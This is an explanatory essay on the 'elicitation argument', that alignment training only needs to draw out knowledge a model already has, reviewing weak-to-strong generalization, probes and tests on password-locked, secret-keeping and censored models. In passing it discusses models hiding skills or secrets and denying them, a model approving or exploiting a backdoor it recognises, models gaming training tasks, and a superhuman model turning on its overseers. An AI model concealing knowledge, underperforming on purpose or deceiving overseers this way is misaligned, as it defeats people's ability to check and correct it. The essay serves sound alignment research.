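# The elicitation argument: alignment training as drawing out what a model already knows

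## What the argument claims and what it needs

The elicitation argument is that people can align an AI system, or make it do what they intend, even when it knows more than the people who train it. According to the argument, alignment training does not have to teach the system anything superhuman. The system acquired its knowledge earlier, so alignment training only has to get it to report that knowledge and act on it. Researchers at OpenAI stated the argument most clearly in December 2023. Others have relied on it since, some cautiously and some almost entirely.

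### How developers train a language model

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce more text. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model goes through an enormous body of text and predicts what comes next at each point. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers a little to make the actual continuation more likely. Nobody marks which parts of the text are true, but predicting it well requires a great deal of knowledge, since the next line of a proof depends on the mathematics and the next line of a program depends on what the program does. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, which produces what is called a base model.

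Base models are awkward to use because they continue a text in whatever way such text usually goes on. If someone pastes in a program and asks "Does this contain a backdoor?", a base model might produce an answer, another question, or a forum comment about the code's formatting. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) reports that the base version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generated text well but did not readily follow instructions.

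Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. In fine-tuning on examples, people write good answers and developers train the model to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the main model so that its answers score highly with it. Both methods train the model toward the judgment of a supervisor, which can be a person or another model. The answers or ratings the supervisor provides are called labels.

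### Why a weak supervisor looks like a ceiling

Suppose a model reviews a million-line program. The owner wants to know whether the program contains a backdoor, a hidden way for whoever planted it to get past the program's security. No person can check a program that long.

Suppose a human rater compares two reviews of a program. One reports no problems and describes the program's parts neatly. The other claims that three harmless-looking functions, in three different files, together accept a secret password. A rater who cannot tell which review is right will choose the one that looks better, and RLHF will reward whatever made it look better. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that training on faulty human judgment can produce models that imitate human mistakes, and models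 that become more convincing to people without becoming more accurate.

Let *f*(*x*) be the true answer about program *x*, and *g*(*x*) the supervisor's answer. Training on the supervisor's labels rewards agreement with *g*, so it pushes the model away from the right answer on every program where *f* and *g* differ. With unlimited data, the best-fitting model is *g* itself. Burns and colleagues accept that fitting the labels naively and without limit should yield perfect imitation of the supervisor and no improvement. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, similarly notes that a model could in principle lower its prediction error by learning the supervisor's inaccuracies along with the task. So a reviewer who misses four in ten backdoors would seem bound to train a model that misses the same ones.

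### The argument as Burns and colleagues state it

Burns and colleagues, however, expect strong pretrained models to generally have good internal representations of the tasks that matter for alignment already. Their example is a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Humans cannot reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Intuitively, they reason, a model that can generate complicated code should also know whether that code follows the user's instructions. If so, the supervisor does not have to teach the model a new capability, and the researchers "simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows". They hope the model will then solve even hard problems for which the supervisor's labels are incomplete or wrong. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers,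 draws the same contrast between teaching new tasks from scratch and eliciting latent knowledge, which is information a model holds and can use but does not state when asked.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested the idea by training large models on labels produced by small ones. The large models usually did better than the small models that supervised them, but often did much worse than they could when trained on correct labels.

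The argument depends on the difference between teaching a model something new and pointing to something it already knows. To teach a model to find backdoors, people would have to supply a large collection of programs with correct verdicts, covering the subtle cases as well as the crude ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, consider nearly this case and judge that good labels for secure and subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive, especially where software written by an AI differs greatly from the code in which people have found vulnerabilities before. For the million-line program, people may not be able to produce the labels at all. Pointing requires much less, because the model can already sort programs in many ways and the human only has to indicate which way is wanted. A clear question might be enough, or a few dozen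 short programs in which the backdoor is easy to see.

### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The model already holds the relevant knowledge.
2. It takes little information to select that knowledge from among the other things the model could use to produce its answers.
3. A supervisor who lacks the knowledge can supply that information.
4. A model selected in this way also acts on what it knows.

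The argument supports its conclusion, that such a supervisor can align the model, only if all four premises hold. If each premise had an 80 percent probability and they were independent, the probability that all four hold would be about 41 percent. A model for which one premise fails might still turn out well, but for some other reason. One possible reason is scalable oversight, a family of methods that strengthen the human's judgment, for instance by having AI assistants criticise the work under review.

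Whether premise 1 is true depends on the model and the question. If the reviewing model never formed any representation of whether the million-line program has a backdoor, training has nothing to draw out, and the model's answer is a guess, possibly a confident one. Burns and colleagues infer the knowledge from a skill, but that inference is weaker for the backdoor than for their own example. A model has to keep track of what a user asked for in order to write the program, but it has had no comparable need to work out what a skilled attacker hid in somebody else's program. To look for evidence against premise 1, researchers could plant backdoors in programs themselves, so that they know the right answers, and train the model on many correct labels. If it still did no better than chance on new programs, that would be strong but not conclusive evidence against the premise, since the training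 method might be at fault.

Premise 2 is about quantity. Suppose the base model has a thousand concepts for sorting programs into two piles, such as whether a program contains a backdoor, contains a bug, looks untidy, or would alarm a human reviewer. Picking one of them takes about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and ten correct yes-or-no labels can supply that much. Picking one of a million takes about twenty. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, each carries at most 1 − *H*(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits, where *H* is the binary entropy function, so about thirty-six labels are needed instead of ten. These are minimums for an ideal learner, and actual training needs more, but they are tiny compared with what it would take to describe every way of hiding a backdoor.

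The premise has some experimental support. When Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models on questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, 1,024 good examples did not reliably bring out what the smaller Llama-3-8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what Llama-3-70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy with only ten. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples, and GPT-4o-mini had already gone through post-training, which may explain part of its result. MMLU is also a favorable test, because the pretraining text is full of people answering similar questions. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman knowledge may be harder to elicit because no person wrote it down. If a model needed fresh labels for each new type of backdoor, or if its accuracy kept climbing through many thousands of labels, premise 2 would be in doubt,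 because training would look much more like teaching.

Without premise 3, the supervisor might be unable to provide the information even if little of it is needed. The thirty-six labels above were enough only because their errors were random, whereas human errors have patterns. If reviewers regularly miss backdoors spread over several files, then "contains a backdoor" might match 80 percent of their labels, while "would alarm a human reviewer" matches all of them. Adding labels then strengthens the evidence for the wrong concept. In the alignment literature, a system that learns the wrong concept in this way is called a human simulator. It answers with what a human evaluator would believe, whereas a direct translator would answer with what the model itself takes to be true. Labels can also be incomplete. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises earlier theoretical work in which weak labels leave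 out the parts of a task that the weaker teacher cannot represent. For example, a reviewer who has never considered that a compiler could insert a backdoor will give no label that bears on that possibility.

Premise 3 would hold if a model's training settled on the truth more readily than on the supervisor's opinion, which depends on which of the two is more salient to the model. Burns and colleagues found evidence on both sides. Larger student models copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, an encouraging result that the researchers had not expected. But when every prompt included the supervisor's verdict, which made copying trivial, the students recovered on average 0.2 percent of the gap between the supervisor's performance and their own ceiling, compared with roughly 20 percent in the ordinary version. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people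 think, so the version with the verdict included may be the more relevant one. A model that fails on the same programs as its supervisor, even though other tests show that it has the right answer, would be evidence against premise 3.

If all of that is true, the program's owner has a model that answers truthfully when asked about backdoors. Premise 4 is still needed because the same model may be working elsewhere as an agent, merging code and running programs, with nobody asking it anything. It could recognise the backdoor and approve the code anyway because its instructions reward speed, or it could use the backdoor. Burns and colleagues allow for two uses of an elicited capability. The more modest use is as an oracle that people query by hand. The more ambitious use is as a reward model for training other behaviour, which works only if the elicited concept stays accurate while another model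 is, in effect, searching for its mistakes. The oracle doesn't need premise 4, but it only gives advice and doesn't determine how the model acts. A model that condemns an action when asked but takes it when the occasion arises would be evidence against premise 4.

### From "pointing helps" to "pointing is enough"

People who use the argument rely on it to very different degrees. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, relied on it little in a companion post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He wrote that relying on generalisation alone for tasks nobody can evaluate would be a "leap of faith", and that he was personally not a fan. In his view, a superhuman model could tell when its overseers were taking that leap, and this would be a natural moment for the model to turn on them. He preferred to combine the approach with other methods, for example by training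 a model with scalable oversight and then checking it against a reward model trained on weak labels.

The 2023 paper goes further and describes such techniques as a possible key ingredient in aligning superhuman models. It also lists the plan's assumptions, which Burns and colleagues do not think are necessarily valid. The first is that base models will be highly intelligent without having long-term goals of their own, and so will not deceive their trainers from the start. The second is that concepts such as honesty will be natural to the model, in a form people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. The third is that the gap to bridge is moderate, perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective computing power.

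By 2025 some researchers were trying to elicit what a model knows without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues train a model on labels it generates itself, selected for consistency with one another, and they write that such algorithms "could be key to eventually aligning superhuman models". They say people still have to describe the task or write down principles, because the method gives limited control over the result. The method also cannot find a concept that is not salient to the model. For example, it does no better than chance at identifying one person's private fondness for poems about the sun. In 2026 researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog made a larger claim, that a general solution to the problem of supervision by a weaker party would open the way to automated research on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade.

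People at the far end expect alignment more or less by default. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth asked whether a powerful learner trained without labels would pick up human values, and gave alignment by this route about a 10 percent chance of working. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is far more confident in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He argues that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, that further training quickly pushes them towards the good, and that the tools now available "will probably suffice", though he says he is not fully convinced. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) presents post-training as a selection among norms that the model has already absorbed from human text. According to the essay, this view would be refuted if post-training aligned a system with no human-generated content in its training data as easily as it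 aligns a language model.

These writers have changed what the model is supposed to know. In the code review, it has to know that the backdoor is there, which no human knows. In alignment by default, it has to know human norms, which people know well. That makes the first three premises much easier to grant, since the text is full of norms and supervisors can recognise good behaviour. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 4, which the two recent essays support least confidently. Cosmos Institute concedes that being able to play a saint does not make an actor a saint. Garriga-Alonso observes that models caught gaming their training tasks know they are doing wrong while they do it. He finds this reassuring, because a model that knows can be used to monitor itself, but it also shows that a model can know an action is wrong and still take it.

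Leike had grown more optimistic by January 2026, when he wrote *Alignment is not solved*. By then at Anthropic, he reported that simple interventions had made production models behave much better during 2025. But people could still read and understand what those models produced, and he called aligning models whose output people can't understand an unsolved problem. He plans to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, whose work people can follow, and leave the harder problem to it. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, raises a similar concern in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, where he says that once models are "qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down".

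## Establishing what the model knows

The elicitation argument's first premise is that the model already has the relevant knowledge. To test this, researchers have to decide what counts as having knowledge. Asking the model, the obvious method, can overestimate or underestimate what it knows, because a model may guess correctly or fail to produce an answer that it would readily pick from a list.

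Researchers use four main standards to decide whether a model knows something. The simplest is whether it answers correctly. Another is whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of what it would generate itself. A third uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. If the probe can predict the answer from the activations, the model counts as knowing it. Finally, a model might count as knowing something only if it uses the information in other tasks.

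The standards can give conflicting results for a single model. Suppose the model reviewing the million-line program reports that it found no backdoor. Given a list of possible faults, it might still rate the real backdoor as the likeliest. A probe might correctly distinguish programs with backdoors from clean ones nine times in ten. Yet the same model might call the compromised functions as if they were safe when it writes new code on top of the program. Whether alignment training has anything to draw out of this model depends on which of these results one trusts.

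Correct answers are the easiest evidence to collect, and benchmarks such as MMLU use them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three open models answer about 1,700 factual questions a thousand times each. The models' default answers, formed by taking the most likely next piece of text at every step, were right for 21 percent of the questions. For 44 percent, at least one of the thousand answers was right. The larger figure includes some lucky guesses, while the smaller one leaves out facts that the models would have given on another try.

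### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues replace the single answer with a ranking. For each question they gather the right answers, in their various wordings, and a set of plausible wrong ones. Every right answer forms a pair with every wrong one, so *m* right and *n* wrong answers make *m* × *n* pairs. A scoring method then gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge of the fact is

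*K* = (pairs in which the right answer has the strictly higher score) / (*m* × *n*).

Full knowledge means *K* = 1, and a method that scored answers at random would average about one half. The complete definition also averages *K* over all phrasings of the question.

Under this definition, a model's level of knowledge depends on the method used to score its answers. Three methods use what an outsider can observe: the probability that the model produces the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted to check it. The fourth method is a probe. On this account, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts when the probe's average *K* is higher than that of the best outward method by a statistically significant margin.

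One example is small enough to work by hand. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus and Volvo Buses makes it, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. The candidate answers and their scores were these:

| Answer | Right? | Produces it | Same, adjusted for length | Calls it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
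| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. In the column for producing an answer, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers but lower than "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so *K* is 3/8. When the model judges answers it is shown, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two. Ties don't count, so *K* is 5/8. The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so *K* is 1.

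The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" is only 0.465, though. Used as a true-or-false test with a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would have rejected every answer on the list. The results also depend on the choice of candidates. If "Volvo" and "BMW engines" had been the only two, all four methods would have received full marks.

The full experiment covered spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because such facts are hard to guess. A larger model from another family graded the answers. For 64 percent of questions, the dataset's answer was not among the thousand answers, so the researchers added it. They trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, giving it one right answer and one wrong answer that the model had produced for each question. This pairing matters because, if the right answers came from familiar questions and the wrong ones from unfamiliar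 questions, the probe might learn to detect whether the model is familiar with a question instead of which answer is right.

The probe beat the best outward method for every model and every kind of fact. The average relative gap was 40 percent, so if the best outward method ranked 50 percent of pairs correctly, a probe with that gap would rank 70 percent correctly. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but 14 percent for Llama-3-8B, largely because Llama was good at checking answers it was shown. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in a thousand tries. That share fell to 7.2 percent when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent.

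These results support the first premise, but the practical gain was small. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the model's own thousand answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. It would have reached 32 percent if the right answer had always been on the list. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labeled questions, whereas the outward methods had no training and the researchers had not tuned the prompts for accuracy. A little fine-tuning might get the model to express some of its hidden knowledge. That would fit the elicitation argument well, but the experiment does not test it. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters, because generating a thousand answers per question with larger ones would have taken too much compute.

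### The same fact in other words

The definition averages over every phrasing of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used one phrasing per question to save computing time. Other researchers have since measured how much results vary with phrasing, and the variation is large enough to affect any claim about what a model knows.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, collected 4,411 facts and mathematical problems and tested 16 models on 76,766 versions of them, which varied the wording, format, surrounding context and language. They recorded each model's internal state just before it began to answer. After removing the shift that a given change caused for all items alike, they measured how far each item's state had moved and divided this by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. If the result is *d*, the item's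 stability is 1 / (1 + *d*). A score of 1 means that the state did not move, and a score of 0.5 means that the change moved it about as far as switching to a different item of the same kind would.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, had an average stability of 0.407 on factual items, meaning a drift of roughly one and a half times the distance between facts. Even with that much drift, it answered 81 percent of the factual questions correctly. Stability was still somewhat predictive of accuracy. Among items the model got right in the original wording, it answered 83.8 percent of the stable ones correctly under a new kind of change, against 66.3 percent of the unstable ones. Larger models were not reliably more stable. From the 14-billion-parameter to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.811 while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

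This association may not be causal. A famous fact appears in the training text many times and in many forms, which could separately make its representation stable and the model's answers about it robust. The figures are still useful to someone auditing a model, because they show that a right answer to one wording of a question can be a poor guide to how the model will answer another.

The conversation before a question can affect a model's answer as much as the question's wording. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a particular false answer, for up to four messages, until the model accepted it. The researchers saved the conversation at that point and asked the question again with different parts of the history in place. Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in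 16 of 46 cases with the full history and in 42 of 46 when the history held only the original question and a neutral reply. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so it had not lost the fact, and something in the conversation had kept it from giving the answer.

The false claims may have been only part of the cause. In a related run, Dutta and colleagues deleted all of the user's pressure but kept the model's earlier correct answer, and Llama was right in only 23 of the 46 cases. The last message in that test was an instruction to disregard any prior claims, so Llama may have disregarded its own correct answer.

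The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the false answer on 62 of 67 questions, about the same rate as Llama, then answered all 62 correctly when asked again in the same conversation. Models that failed to answer correctly sometimes hedged or declined instead of standing by the false claim. In one set of 126 follow-ups with the full history, across five models, 68 answers were right, 20 endorsed the falsehood, 36 hedged or declined, and two were wrong in some other way. Dutta and colleagues therefore describe whether a fact is accessible under stated conditions, and say that a claim about internal representation needs separate evidence.

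### Information the model may never use

A probe may not supply that evidence. It measures the activations directly, so its results don't depend on wording or conversation, but it can find information that the model never uses.

Suppose the activations of the code-reviewing model record three things about each program: whether some function compares a user's input with a fixed string, whether some function can skip the login check, and whether the first can trigger the second. The model needs each of these for ordinary work such as completing code. With a few hundred labelled programs, a probe can learn to give each signal a weight of 1 and flag a program when the total reaches 3. It will detect this sort of backdoor very well, but the probe is doing the addition. If the model itself never combines the three signals, it has the information needed to identify a backdoor but hasn't identified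 one. Training it to report what it knows about backdoors would then have to teach it to combine the signals. That is a small addition to what the model can do, but under the elicitation argument, training should only have to draw out what the model already knows.

The danger is greatest for conclusions like this, which can be computed from parts, and smaller for memorised facts. A simple weighted sum could hardly compute whom someone married unless the model had stored some link between the two names, so the probe in *Inside-Out* probably did read stored associations. This doesn't show that the model used them, and in the 9 percent of cases where the right answer never appeared, it evidently did not use them to answer.

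In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions under which it makes sense to call something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They treat each as a matter of degree and leave open whether any language model meets them.

Accuracy means that a probe's readings should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to be well informed. Accuracy alone is a weak test, because researchers can only check it on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein had already shown how the test can mislead. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that looked very accurate on a dataset in which no sentence contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris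 is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, which is about chance, even when the probes had seen other negated sentences in training.

Coherence requires the representation to obey logic. It should classify a sentence and its negation oppositely, classify two sentences with the same meaning alike, and classify compound sentences consistently with their parts. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the representation should classify exactly one of those answers as true. However, a model could also represent what is true in a fictional world, which is coherent too, or what a particular group of people believes, which is more or less coherent. Contrast-consistent search, a method of finding a model's knowledge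 without labels, relies on coherence, so it may find one of these instead of the truth.

Uniformity, the requirement that one way of decoding the representation work across subjects, may matter most for the elicitation argument. People will train a probe where they know the answers, perhaps on short programs with obvious backdoors, and then rely on it where they don't. If the model represents truth differently in short and long programs, the probe will fail on the long ones, where people need it. The evidence is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, whose experiments Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, found that the direction in activation space that marks truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, and they expect better decoding methods to improve the results.

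A probe can find a representation that the model never uses. To rule this out, researchers must show that the model draws on the representation when it works out what to output. They find the direction in the model's activations that seems to mark a statement as true, push the activations the opposite way while the model is running, and check whether its behaviour gets worse in the way they would expect. For example, if they flip the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry", a model that used it might stop recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler version, in which they flipped the supposed truth signal for a statement and measured how much the model's own true-or-false judgement changed.

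Even this can mislead. Judging statements true or false is the task most like the probe's training, and a signal that drives those verdicts might have no influence when the model is writing code. A push along some direction can also disturb other things that share it. In the backdoor example, it would alter all three ingredients at once and might change the model's behaviour even though the model had reached no verdict. Herrmann and Levinstein add a deeper difficulty. People do not know what overall procedure a language model follows, so they cannot say in advance how a false belief should affect what it does. A model that was trying to deceive would also do better with true beliefs, and corrupting them would have quite different effects than it would in an honest model.

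### Models with known secrets

Researchers can test a method for reading a model's knowledge by applying it to a model whose hidden knowledge they already know. They usually build this model themselves.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes only in the honest setting, then tested them in the Bob setting to see whether they followed the truth or the model's output. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one. The best method closed 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those in the probe's training. The second figure matters more for alignment, because overseers will also train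 on questions they can manage and hope the results carry over to harder ones. However, the design made the probe's task easier, because the model still had to answer correctly when Bob was absent, which encouraged it to represent the truth in an accessible form.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill, rather than a fact, by imitating a much weaker model unless a password appeared in the prompt. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore it completely, and sometimes unlocked other skills that the demonstrations did not cover. A few examples cannot teach a model to program, so this is one of the clearest cases of elicitation in the literature. Reinforcement learning also often worked,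 using only grades on the model's attempts and no demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable in the situation the elicitation argument is meant for, where nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people demonstrating.

In both designs, the experimenters inferred the hidden knowledge from what the model did when unlocked. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also tested directly whether models could use what they hid. The researchers trained three families of models to act on a secret while denying that they had it. Models in one family gave hints about a secret word, those in another followed an encoded instruction, and those in the third tailored their advice to the user's gender. Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers gave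 each model a task that it could do well only by using its secret. Each scored about as well as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt, while models with neither the training nor the prompt did little or no better than chance, so by the standard of use the trained models knew their secrets.

A second, smaller model acted as the auditor. It saw the output of an extraction method and had to guess the secret. The most successful methods had the secret-keeping model continue dialogue that someone else had begun. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the encoded instruction and for the user's gender. The instruction result is more impressive because the auditor had to reconstruct the instruction in words, although it had five attempts, while guessing between two genders succeeds 50 percent of the time by chance. Most methods largely failed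 to extract the secret word, apparently because the training had suppressed that one word so strongly.

Methods that look inside the model beat simply reading its replies in the other two settings, but by less than the dialogue methods did. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a question without recalling the secret, so its activations at that moment may not contain it. The same problem applies to any method that examines a model's internals. A negative result could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that the knowledge was not active when it was measured.

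They also report a mistake in an earlier draft, where they fine-tuned two of the three families on data that was nearly all about the secret. This biased the models' activations toward the secret at all times, and the internal methods looked unrealistically good on the secret word. The advantage shrank after the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples. The way a test model is built can therefore make a method look better than it is.

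Censored models avoid part of this problem, because nobody created them for an experiment. Some Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer truthfully, so they have at least some of the knowledge. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on such subjects and listed more than 1,500 facts that complete answers would contain. They took the facts from an uncensored American model and checked them with another.

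The largest recovery came from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Over ten answers to each question, it revealed 26 percent of the facts before treatment and 73 percent after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. None of the examples touched on the sensitive subjects, so the fine-tuning cannot have taught the model those facts. It may not have taught the model much honesty either, because fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, as did filling the model's context with unrelated conversations. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods work by damaging the model's ability to conceal. If so, the results are good evidence that the knowledge exists but weaker evidence that one can direct a model to tell the truth.

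The models could also judge their own answers. When the researchers showed a model one of its replies as though another system had written it and asked whether the reply was accurate, the model's verdicts were nearly as good as those of an uncensored model. How they asked made a large difference. When they asked the smaller Qwen model directly whether its last reply had contained falsehoods, it answered yes more often after truthful replies than after false ones. Compared with the models' own verdicts, a probe trained on unrelated factual statements did about as well for the smaller model and somewhat worse for the larger one. No method removed all the false answers.

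The two projects' results suggest that a method which passes calibration on one kind of secret may fail on another, even when the models are similar in size and mostly the same people run the tests. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was one of the methods that exceeded 90 percent on the purpose-built models, but it left both censored Qwen models less honest than they were with no treatment.

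### What calibration cannot settle

In all of these tests the experimenters knew what they were looking for. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor whether to guess a word, an instruction or a gender. Casademunt and colleagues checked answers against a list of facts. They also favoured questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused, so their rates describe knowledge that the model already revealed some of the time. A reviewer with a million-line program has no such list. The reviewer can at least ask whether the program contains a backdoor, but the model may know of other dangers that nobody has thought to ask about.

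Some methods for drawing out a model's knowledge use the experimenter's own knowledge of the answer. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.7 percent at bringing hidden knowledge to the surface, well ahead of older methods. But its procedure takes the correct answer as an input, looks for internal features that make that answer more probable, and strengthens them. This can show that an adjustment pushes a model towards a known answer, but it cannot show that the model already had that answer. The procedure is also no use to someone who needs to find out the answer.

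When a method fails, the two kinds of test model support different conclusions. Cywiński and colleagues had shown that their purpose-built models used the secrets, so every failed guess was a failure of the extraction method. For the censored model, no one knows whether the 27 percent of facts it never revealed are facts it still conceals or facts that a small model never learned, and the same doubt would apply to any deployed system. The secrets in the purpose-built models also came from a single round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that arise during long and varied training could be more spread out in the model and harder to extract.

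The other limit is that the tests cover only things people already know and have written about, such as spouses, record labels, the meaning of an encoded instruction and the events of 1989. Otherwise nobody could have graded the answers. Planted backdoors have the same limit, because people can plant only what they can devise. A model might represent a subtler flaw in terms that match no human concept, and there would then be no particular reason to expect a probe trained on planted backdoors to respond to it.

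## Measuring how much alignment training adds

To test the second premise, that selecting a model's knowledge takes little information, researchers have to measure how much information training supplies. They first counted training examples, and more recently have counted the bits needed to describe the change training makes to the model. Reinforcement learning needs separate treatment because the model learns from scores on its own attempts.

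### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers. The resulting model, LIMA, followed instructions well without any reinforcement learning. Zhou's team concluded that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues soon got base models to follow instructions without fine-tuning, using only a carefully written prompt. They also found that fine-tuning mainly changes how often a model uses stylistic words.

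Critics replied that style is the easy part of alignment training. In 2024 Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues showed that scores on many tasks, including reasoning, keep rising as training examples are added, well beyond a thousand. Nathan Lambert made a similar objection in his 2025 book on RLHF. If the hypothesis means that a few examples bring a model to its best score, Raghavendra's results refute it. But Zhou and colleagues did not define knowledge or say how much of a model's best performance a few examples should bring out, so the two sides could agree on the data and still disagree about the hypothesis.

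### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these vague terms with a length. In their definition, a task *T* has a distribution *p* of inputs and a rule *S*(*x*, *y*) that scores the output *y* for the input *x*. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs:

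score(*P*) = E<sub>*x*∼*p*</sub>[*S*(*x*, *P*(*x*))].

The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

*C*(*T*, δ) = min { len(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ }.

For GSM8K at 90 percent, this program would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain a command of English as well as arithmetic. Now let the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them in its length, and write *P*<sub>θ</sub> for the program with that access. The complexity of the task given the model is

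*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = min { len(*P*) : score(*P*<sub>θ</sub>) ≥ δ }.

The difference, *C*(*T*, δ) − *C*(*T*, δ | θ), is the information that the model contains about the task. In this form, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks *C*(*T*, δ) is large and *C*(*T*, δ | θ) is small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off for "small". They plot the best score against program length, which can accommodate the critics' finding because a short program might achieve most of the score and a much longer one the rest.

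Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built theirs as Python scripts, without counting standard software libraries, in three ways:

- **Prompts.** The program stores a few solved examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of every question.
- **Training data.** The program stores a set of examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the questions.
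- **Adapters.** The program stores a small set of additional weights, trained beforehand, and attaches them to the model.

The program stores text that the model has compressed. Text to which the model gives probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits, so text with probability 1/2 takes one bit and text with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Examples that mostly match what the model would have predicted therefore add very little to the program's length.

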